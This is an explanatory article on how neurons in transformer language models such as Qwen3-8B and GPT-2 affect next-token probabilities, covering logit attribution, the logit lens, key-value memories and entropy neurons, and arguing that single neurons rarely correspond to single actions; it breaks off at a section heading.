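# How neurons in a transformer shape the next token, and why one neuron rarely stands for one action

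## How a transformer turns text into probabilities for the next token

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A chatbot's reply is produced by running the program repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. A transformer contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. They only loosely resemble brain cells, but the name makes it easy to imagine that one neuron might stand for one thing, such as a word, a topic or an act like asking a question, and that whoever found the neuron could switch the act on or off. Whether this is right depends on what these neurons compute and what happens to their output afterwards.

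### From text to vectors

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. In *Key Concepts*, a page of Qwen's documentation, the string " tokenization" becomes " token" and "ization", and the leading space is part of the first token. As a rule of thumb, a token covers three or four characters of English text, or fewer than two of Chinese. The tokenizer can represent any word, because it builds words that have no token of their own from smaller pieces.

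The size of the vocabulary depends slightly on what is counted. The splitting method yields 151,643 tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 151,669, which presumably includes control markers such as the one that ends a reply. The configuration file that Qwen publishes with the model gives 151,936, which sets the size of the model's matrices. The 267 entries beyond the report's count match no token and are most likely padding.

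Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix, a table of numbers that the model learned in training. In Qwen3-8B, each row has 4,096 numbers and the whole table has about 622 million. A token's row is its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that one can also picture as a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans, so any difference between the two has to come from the layers above.

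Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward network" instead). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same width and adds it on. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, a term from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. At the top of the network, then:

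final vector = embedding + 36 attention updates + 36 MLP updates

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same thing as a formal proposition: after any layer, the stream exactly equals its initial state plus every update so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one block adds stays there unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

### Attention, MLP and normalisation

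Information moves from one token position to another only in the attention blocks. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel (32 per layer in Qwen3-8B). A head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from every position up to and including the current one. It scores each key by its dot product with the query, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Positions with higher scores get more weight, and the weights sum to one. The head also computes a "value" vector from each of these positions. It mixes the values according to the weights, multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. So if a head at "bank" puts most of its weight on "river" a few words earlier, it adds information from "river" to the stream at "bank".

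In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, this means only the last position has access to the entire text, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes attention as routing information across tokens and the MLP block as transforming each position independently. The MLP block, which contains the neurons, uses the same weights at every position, but its input differs between positions, so its output does too.

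A normalisation step rescales the vector entering each block before the block computes anything. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that early transformers normalised each block's output, whereas modern ones normalise its input. Qwen3 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling every number in the stream leaves the block's input practically unchanged, because the division removes the vector's length and keeps its direction. The rescaling applies only to the copy that enters the block, not to the stream itself.

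### From the last vector to a token

After layer 36, a final RMSNorm rescales the stream at the last position. The model then multiplies the rescaled vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled vector with a token's column is that token's logit, or raw score. Qwen3-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while Qwen3 models up to Qwen3-4B use one matrix for both.

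Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Every token therefore gets a nonzero probability, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. After the words "A report about the Impressionists", the model gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logits differed by 3.1, so "has", the grammatical choice, was about e^3.1, or 22, times as likely as "have". Nearly 98% of the probability went to other continuations, many of them also good English.

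To choose a token, the software around the network divides all the logits by a number called the temperature, applies the softmax and draws at random from the resulting distribution. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, and one above 1 shrinks them. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page recommends 0.6 when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At that setting, a gap of 3.1 becomes 5.2, so odds of 22 to 1 become about 175 to 1. The recommended settings also limit the draw to the 20 most probable tokens ("top-k"), and then to the smallest group of those whose probabilities add up to 95% ("top-p"). The page warns against greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because it can lead to endless repetition.

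The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next position. Because each token is drawn at random, two runs on the same prompt can produce different tokens at the first draw, even though every number inside the network was the same until then.

### What an MLP neuron is

A neuron in an older transformer such as GPT-2 has one vector of input weights and one output vector, both as wide as the residual stream. Let x be the normalised vector that enters the block. Leaving out a constant that some models add, the neuron computes:

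activation = f(input weights · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × output vector

The dot is a dot product, so the neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of x. The function f is fixed. The original choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. The block's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions.

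Current models mostly use a gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the single weighted sum with a product of two, and one of the variants, SwiGLU, became the usual choice:

activation = Swish(gate weights · x) × (up weights · x)

Here Swish(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and slightly below zero when z is moderately negative. Qwen's configuration file lists it as SiLU, another name for the same function. A gated neuron therefore has two vectors of input weights but only one output vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses the same terms, except that it uses "in" for the weights called "up" here.

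The third set of weights adds parameters, so Shazeer compensated by cutting the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048. At equal size, the prediction error (log-perplexity, where lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists Llama from its second version on, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen as users of SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses a close relative with GELU in place of Swish. Attention has changed more than the MLP blocks since then. In the Qwen3.5 configurations that *ArchSpace* (2026) describes, three out of every four layers replace standard attention with a different mechanism, but the MLP blocks still use SwiGLU.

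Gating matters for anyone who wants to interpret a neuron, because it frees the sign of the activation. With ReLU an activation is zero or positive. With SwiGLU all four combinations of signs occur:

| Gate sum | Up sum | Swish(gate sum) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

A negative activation adds the output vector in reverse, so a single neuron can push the stream in opposite directions. Negative activations are not rare. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded the neurons of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model over about 20 million tokens of text. In one last-layer neuron, the gate sum was positive and the up sum negative 67.7% of the time, which makes the activation negative. This was unexpected because the neuron's gate and up weights were very similar, which should give sums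 of the same sign and so mostly positive activations.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents. They base this count on the formula above. Swish hardly changes a large positive gate sum, so the activation is then roughly the product of the gate and up sums. For an input of given length, that product is largest when the input points midway between the gate and up vectors, and most negative when it points along the difference between them.

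A neuron's activation is a continuous number that the model computes separately at every token position. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each neuron has 1,000 activations, some perhaps large and many close to zero. People often say that a neuron "fires", as if it were a switch, but the formula has no threshold between "on" and "off", so researchers who want one have to choose it themselves.

Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each MLP block, three times the width of its residual stream, and 442,368 neurons across its 36 layers. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so together the neurons hold about 5.4 billion weights, roughly two thirds of the model's total. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 442 million neuron activations. In the largest Qwen3 model, each layer has 128 smaller MLPs, known as experts, and only 8 of them run for any one token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.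 Most of that model's neurons therefore have no activation at a given position.

Neurons are better candidates for individual study than the 4,096 entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the stream's coordinates, and adjusting all the matrices around it to match, gives a model that behaves identically, so no single entry has special standing. Inside the MLP block, a rotation would change the result because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues concludes that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something individually. A neuron may still lack a single meaning, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons if features share neurons, which is called superposition.

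Researchers test what a neuron does in two standard ways. Ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, to see what changes in the output. For example, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) zeroes a chosen set of neurons at every token position except the first. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to change the output.

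Both interventions change numbers, which in turn changes the probabilities for the next token. No step from embedding to softmax is labelled "ask a question" or "call a tool", and an action of that kind usually takes many tokens, each with its own pass through the network and its own random draw. Since a neuron is a number and the output is a probability distribution, it is unclear what it would mean for a neuron to "be" an action.

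## What one neuron adds directly to the token scores

A neuron's output stays in the residual stream through the final layer unless a later layer cancels it. The last step, from the stream to the logits, is almost entirely a matrix multiplication, so we can calculate how much each neuron directly contributes to each token's logit. These contributions already conflict with the idea that a neuron promotes just one word.

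### A logit as a sum over components

Let h be the final vector at the last position, r its root mean square, and u the unembedding column of some token. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, but these constants are the same for every text, so one can multiply them into u beforehand. Then:

logit = (u · h) ÷ r

The vector h is the embedding plus everything that the attention heads and neurons added, and the dot product of u with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. Every component therefore has its own term in the logit. For a neuron it is:

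neuron's term = activation × (u · output vector) ÷ r

In Qwen3-8B, each logit is a sum of 443,521 such terms: one for the embedding, 1,152 for the attention heads and 442,368 for the neurons.

The value of r depends on h, and so slightly on the neuron itself. The usual approach is to take r from the actual run and treat it as a constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for LayerNorm, the older relative of RMSNorm that GPT-2 uses. The terms then add up to the logit the model produced, but they only roughly indicate what the logit would have been without the neuron, because removing it would also change r. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, presents a theorem that a neuron's contribution to the logits is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". But the proof leaves out normalisation, and the independence holds only for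 this final sum, because the neuron's activation still depends on what neurons in earlier layers added.

The dot product of u with the output vector does not depend on the text, so each neuron has a fixed list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. In any given context, the neuron's activation multiplies every score in the list. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the fixed score the static score and the activation the dynamic coefficient in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*.

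A neuron therefore moves every token's logit at once. To move only one, its output vector would have to be at right angles to the columns of about 150,000 other tokens. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the only vector that meets this condition is the zero vector, which moves no logits.

### Why only differences between logits matter

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities, because the softmax divides it out. So in a vocabulary of three tokens, a neuron that adds 1, 1 and −2 to the logits has the same effect on the probabilities as one that adds 3, 3 and 0, or 0, 0 and −3. The same neuron can therefore be described as promoting the first two tokens or as suppressing the third.

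The zero point of a neuron's scores is arbitrary too. Adding the same vector to every column of the unembedding matrix leaves all the probabilities unchanged but shifts all of a given neuron's scores by the same amount. A score of +1 for a token is therefore informative only in comparison with the neuron's scores for competing tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and a neuron adds 1, 1 and −2 to their logits. The table shows the effect in two contexts.

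| | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context: logits without the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities without the neuron | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probabilities with the neuron | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Second context: logits without the neuron | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Probabilities without the neuron | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 |
| Probabilities with the neuron | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

In the first context, the neuron lowers the probability of "the", which raises the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same factor. "Paris" remains 2.7 times as likely as "Rome". Someone who looked only at "Paris" would see it become more likely and might call this a Paris neuron, even though the neuron doesn't favor "Paris" over "Rome".

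In the second context the identical contribution makes "Paris" twelve times as likely, against a factor of 1.09 in the first. The general rule is:

new probability = old probability × e^(contribution) ÷ A

Here A is the average of e^(contribution) over all tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. In the first context, most of the probability was already on tokens whose logits the neuron raises, so A is 2.49 and those tokens can gain little more probability. In the second, nearly all the probability was on "the", so A is only 0.23. The neuron's effect on a token's probability therefore depends on the logits of every other token, which come from all the other components.

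Under this rule, a token can lose probability even when its contribution is positive. If a neuron adds 1 to "Paris", 3 to "Rome" and nothing to "the" in the first context, "Paris" falls from 0.665 to 0.265. A positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it only if A stays close to 1. Geva and colleagues state the claim without this condition, just after dropping the normalising factor from their derivation.

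### Direct logit attribution

Computing these terms for an actual prediction is called direct logit attribution. Researchers use it to rank heads, layers or single neurons by how much each added to the logit of, say, the correct answer. Comparing two tokens is safer, because only differences between logits matter. Ferrando and colleagues describe this variant in their 2024 primer, which subtracts the component's term for the second token from its term for the first. A positive result suggests that the component favours the first. For the neuron in the table, the result is 0 for "Paris" against "Rome" and 3 for "Paris" against "the", so the choice of comparison token can decide whether a neuron looks important.

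The method measures the direct effect, the part of a neuron's influence that no later layer has processed. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as the unembedding applied to a component's output, plus the unembedding applied to everything that later layers compute after receiving that output. Attribution covers only the first part, so it can mislead if the second part is large. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components erase some of what an earlier attention head wrote to the residual stream. Attribution still counts the erased part as the head's contribution to the logits, even though it never reaches the output.

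The direct effect of a component in an early layer may not be the effect that matters. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the errors of the direct calculation for attention heads. In the worst case, a head's output favours the answer only after a later MLP block has transformed it, and the direct score misses the head's role entirely. The same reasoning applies to neurons. The calculation is as correct for an early neuron as for a late one, but far more layers come after the early neuron and might use its output in other ways.

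### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution grew out of a simpler technique. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist took the residual stream of a 48-layer GPT-2 at intermediate layers and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had ended there. This is the logit lens. In its present form, as Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it, the final normalisation comes first:

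logit lens at a layer = unembedding × normalise(stream after that layer)

Nobody trained the middle layers to be decoded this way, so the results could have been unreadable. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same output, yet look like noise through the lens. According to the post, GPT-2 is mostly readable because each block only adds to the stream, which tends to keep the same directions in use throughout, and because training favours many small changes over a few big ones.

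The middle layers often gave plausible but wrong predictions. One test passage came from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at first and the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175", it showed "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma, though the correct word was "billion". In another passage, the correct next word was "plasma", which had appeared earlier, and it became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

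In the very early layers, however, the readings were sometimes simple guesses and sometimes what nostalgebraist calls "weird nonsense", such as "Garland". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows an example in which the lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. For some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from it at all. Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small linear correction for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output.

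Two things could make an early reading bad: the model may not have worked out the answer yet, or it may hold the relevant information along directions that the unembedding matrix does not read. Comparing the two lenses helps to tell these apart. *Darkness Visible* (2026) ran both on 204,800 tokens with a 12-layer model and counted how often the top token was the correct next one:

| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
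|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Sixth layer | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Ninth layer | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Last layer | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The correction triples the accuracy after the first layer, so the plain lens misses something there. But the corrected reading is still 30 points less accurate than the final one, which suggests that most of the processing happens in later layers. Gupta and colleagues found much the same with the tuned lens on four other models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer. The model has hardly any context after the first layer, so a frequent word is a reasonable guess.

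However, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss intermediate steps because it is trained to match the final output, according to work that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises. The same paper uses a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how later layers change a vector's effect on the output. Any such reading applies only to the point in the model where it is taken. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a token that ranks first at layer 10 before later layers overwrite it.

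### Neurons as key-value memories

We can apply the unembedding matrix to a single neuron's output vector as well as to the whole stream, without running the model on any text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues made the first large attempt at this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), published the same year as the logit lens. They proposed that an MLP block works like a lookup table with one entry per neuron. The neuron's input weights are the key, which determines what text it responds to, and its output vector is the value, which favours the tokens likely to follow such text.

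They tested this on a 16-layer model with ReLU neurons and 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. To study the keys, they sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every neuron, and 3.6 on average, which is evidence against each neuron having a single meaning. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns had more to do with content, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

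The values fitted the theory less well. For each neuron, the researchers compared the highest-scoring token in its output vector with the word that actually came next in the passage that activated it most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, they matched about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance, but nearly all neurons still failed the test even in these layers. The test was strict, as it used only one passage per neuron and counted only exact matches. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may use different directions from the output, which is also a problem for the logit lens.

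Some neurons behaved like entries in a lookup table. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most, as in "owing in large part". The search for such cases covered the 100 neurons whose output vectors most strongly favoured a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. Even among these, 54 neurons had a top token that was never the next word in their top 50 passages.

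A layer's output also did not usually come from one neuron. In at least 68% of the examples, the MLP block's top token differed from the top token of every one of its 4,096 neurons. When at least one neuron matched the block, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used a looser test than whether a neuron's top token was the right next word. Annotators looked for anything in common among its 30 highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another favoured "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to some such group, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Geva and colleagues think these figures are too low, because it is hard to spot a theme in a list of words and word fragments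 without context (each list took an annotator 8.5 minutes on average). Still, by their count, most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fit no recognisable theme.

To study how tokens reach first place, they also took the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. Tokens that moved into first place and stayed there received 1.3 points on average from these neurons, and 8.5 from the strongest one. Tokens that lost first place received 0.1 on average. They conclude that MLP blocks mainly promote tokens and seldom eliminate them directly. But the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so the 0.1 average shows only that the losing tokens' rivals gained more, and some neurons may still have pushed the losing tokens down.

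Researchers later shifted their interest from reading individual neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break a model's activations down into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the two approaches and found only a small advantage for sparse autoencoders.

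### The " an" neuron

The best case for "one neuron, one token" comes from the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how the model chooses between " a" and " an" before it has produced the word that follows. After some searching, they found a prompt that made " an" the top prediction. It described climbing a pear tree to pick a pear, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it preferred " a".

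They then used activation patching, which means saving an activation from one run and inserting it into another. They ran the lemon prompt, replaced one activation at a time with its value from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference between " an" and " a" this restored. Replacing the output of the whole MLP block in layer 31 (counting from zero) restored 49% of it. Replacing only neuron 892 in that block restored 50%, so the other neurons in the block had almost no net effect.

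One explanation is that the neuron's output vector has a much larger dot product with " an" than with unrelated tokens such as " any" or " had". No other neuron in the model has nearly as large a dot product with " an". In a dataset of about 10 million tokens, the model predicted " an" more often the higher the neuron's activation was. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction.

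This is strong evidence that the neuron promotes " an", but several things made the case unusually easy. The neuron is in one of the last layers, with only four above it that could interfere, and its effect shows up in the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Suppressing " a" would have changed that difference in the same way. Patching whole layers suggested that the information that an apple is coming arrives through attention around layer 26, so the neuron does not compute it alone. The neuron also has high scores for " An", "An" and "an".

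Miller and Neo's next example, a neuron that seemed to stand for " though", also predicted " however". They then searched the whole model for exclusive pairs, in which the neuron scores highest on the token and the token gets its highest score from that neuron. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation tracked how often the model predicted the token. This shows that such neurons exist, but not how common they are, because the search picked out the cleanest cases. Miller and Neo say they do not know whether the dot product measures in general how far a neuron predicts a token. Other neurons or attention heads might produce the same token, later layers might cancel the neuron's contribution, and the neuron might also raise the logits of competing tokens.

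### Splitting a neuron's weights into readable parts

For most neurons, the list of top tokens is a jumble. Avrahamy and colleagues assume that this jumble is a mixture of several readable lists. Their method, ROTATE, tries to separate them using the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

The method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If a vector stands for one coherent concept, it should give extreme scores to a small set of tokens and ordinary scores to the others. A check of this idea used neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

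ROTATE then proceeds in rounds. In each round, it searches for a vector whose token scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the neuron's original weights. It records the result, called a vocabulary channel, masks the tokens that stood out in it, and searches for another. After 50 rounds, the channels together closely reproduce the direction of the original weight vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 would be identical).

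The paper tested this on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first test, a language model described each input channel in words and wrote texts that matched the description. A channel passed if these texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral ones. In the second test, a language model was given texts that strongly activate a neuron and had to pick the description of the relevant channel from among five. For comparison, the paper also described the same neurons using features from sparse autoencoders.

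| | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder features | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed the activation test | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Correct description picked out of five | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested, but its results are far from complete. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the first test. The layers chosen for testing also have vectors that line up well with the vocabulary, so the figures probably overstate how well the method would work in other layers.

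On the output side, researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output vector, inserted the altered vector into the model and had the model generate text. The tokens belonging to the removed channel became 87% to 90% rarer. When the researchers removed a different channel instead, these tokens became 14% to 24% more common on average, with a wide spread between cases. So the channels can be separated, at least by editing the weights.

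They are not separable while the unedited model is running. Different texts can activate a neuron through different input channels, but the neuron has only one activation, and this multiplies the whole output vector. As Avrahamy and colleagues point out, all the output channels contribute whenever the neuron is active. If a neuron's output vector contains one channel for drinks and another for legal terms, raising its activation promotes both. A better reading of the weights does not turn one neuron into several independent controls. (How often neurons mix unrelated concepts in this way is a separate question.)

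### How one neuron can promote and suppress the same tokens

In the 2020 model, a neuron's activation could not be negative, so each neuron could only move a given token's score in one direction. A gated neuron adds its list of token scores when its gate and up sums have the same sign and subtracts it when the signs differ.

With an activation of −1 instead of 1, the neuron from the earlier table would add −1, −1 and 2 to the token scores. In the first context, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 0.665 to 0.245, and that of "the" would rise from 0.090 to 0.665. So we can tell from the list of top tokens for an output vector which tokens the neuron moves together, but not whether it will raise or lower their scores on a given text.

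The four combinations of signs also differ in strength. Swish has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28. When the gate sum is positive, the activation can become very large in either direction. When the gate sum is negative, the activation's size is at most about 0.28 times that of the up sum.

Gerstner and Schütze found that this matters in practice. The OLMo neuron whose activation was so often negative has an output vector that closely matches the token "again". Its gate and up weights both point roughly the opposite way, so from the weights alone it is unclear whether the neuron should be active when "again" is a plausible next word or when it is not. The recorded activations gave a different picture for each combination of signs:

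| Gate sum | Up sum | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Promotes | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Suppresses | Next word often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Suppresses | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Promotes | "again" often correct or plausible, for example after "once" |

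The last row is the only one where the neuron behaves as expected from its output vector. It accounts for 17% of the recorded activations, and they are small. The largest is 1.58, whereas the neuron's activations elsewhere range from −5.12 to 3.48. Neuroscope, an older website for studying neurons, shows only the texts that activate a neuron most. Someone who looked only at this neuron's top examples would have seen "door" and the end of "volcanoes" among them, and missed the cases where the neuron helps produce "again".

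## Effects that pass through later layers and normalisation

A neuron's list of token scores describes only its direct effect. A neuron in layer 10 of Qwen3-8B adds its output vector to a stream that 26 more attention blocks and 26 more MLP blocks take as input. The resulting changes in what those blocks compute are the neuron's indirect effect. A neuron in the last layer has no blocks after it, but the final normalisation before the logits can still produce effects that the token scores don't show.

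### No direct effect, large indirect effect

Suppose the three-token vocabulary from earlier again has logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "the", and an early neuron adds a vector at right angles to all three unembedding columns. Its direct contribution to every logit is zero, so direct logit attribution gives it no credit. But suppose a ReLU neuron in a later layer has input weights pointing along that vector. The early neuron raises the later one's activation from 0 to 3, and each unit of that activation adds 1 to the logit of "the". The logits become 2, 1 and 3. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.665 to 0.245, and that of "the" rises from 0.090 to 0.665. Direct logit attribution assigns the whole change to the later neuron, although zeroing the early one would also undo it completely.

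With a real vocabulary, no output vector is at right angles to every unembedding column, but a neuron's direct effect can still be close to zero if its token scores are all tiny or nearly equal.

To measure a neuron's total effect, researchers ablate it and let the rest of the model run normally. To isolate the direct effect, they ablate it while holding the output of every later block at its original value. The indirect effect is what remains:

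total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

A neuron's direct effect on a logit and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. If a neuron adds 2 to a logit directly and causes later blocks to subtract 2, its total effect on that logit is zero.

### Changing confidence through normalisation

RMSNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and gives the same logits of 2, 1 and 0. A last-layer neuron then adds a vector of length 10, at right angles to the stream and in a direction that the unembedding ignores. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. RMSNorm now divides by a number about 1.414 times as large, which multiplies every logit by about 0.707.

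| | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits without the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities without the neuron | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logits with the neuron | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Probabilities with the neuron | 0.576 | 0.284 | 0.140 |

The neuron adds nothing directly to any logit, yet the probability of "Paris" has fallen by nine percentage points. Setting the temperature to 1.414 would have produced the same probabilities. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order, so a neuron that works only in this way makes the model less confident without changing which token is most likely. Direct logit attribution misses the effect because it treats the divisor as a constant.

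The neuron needs a large vector to do this. A vector of length 1 in the same direction would lengthen the stream only from 10 to 10.05 and shrink the logits by half a percent. If other components have already added something along the ignored direction, a neuron that adds a vector pointing the opposite way shortens the stream and makes the model more confident.

### Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons

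Some real models have neurons that work like this. Researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually large output vectors but hardly any effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a large vector with no use should have shrunk. The researchers called these entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. (In the example above, entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.37 bits.) Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

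Researchers compared six entropy neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference to the random neurons' effect, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Since no layers follow these neurons, the missing part must have come from the change in the divisor.

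Stolfo and colleagues also found about a dozen directions in the stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. They ranked the directions by how strongly this matrix amplifies them, and from around the 755th on, the strength dropped almost to zero. The output vectors of all six entropy neurons lay almost entirely within this last group.

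The same analysis gave broadly consistent results in six other models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. All seven models date from early 2024 or earlier. Qwen3-8B also normalises the stream just before the unembedding, so the mechanism would work there too, but training may not have produced neurons that use it.

Lower confidence helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right. In one case study, entropy neurons lowered the model's confidence on text that repeated an earlier passage, where the next token looks easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a hedge against the large penalty for a confident mistake.

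The same paper describes a second group, token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If the constant of proportionality is c, then apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one:

new probability = old probability × frequency^c

A token 1,000 times as common as another becomes twice as likely relative to it when c is 0.1, and half as likely when c is −0.1. Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in Pythia-410M, because its training text is public and they could count the tokens. The less confident this model was, the closer its output came to the token frequencies (correlation −0.63).

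Token-frequency neurons act on the logits directly, so attribution can detect them, but their top tokens could still be misleading. Someone who found "the", "of" and "and" at the top of such a neuron's list might think it was about function words, when it shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary according to how frequent each token is.

### The last MLP block of GPT-2 Small

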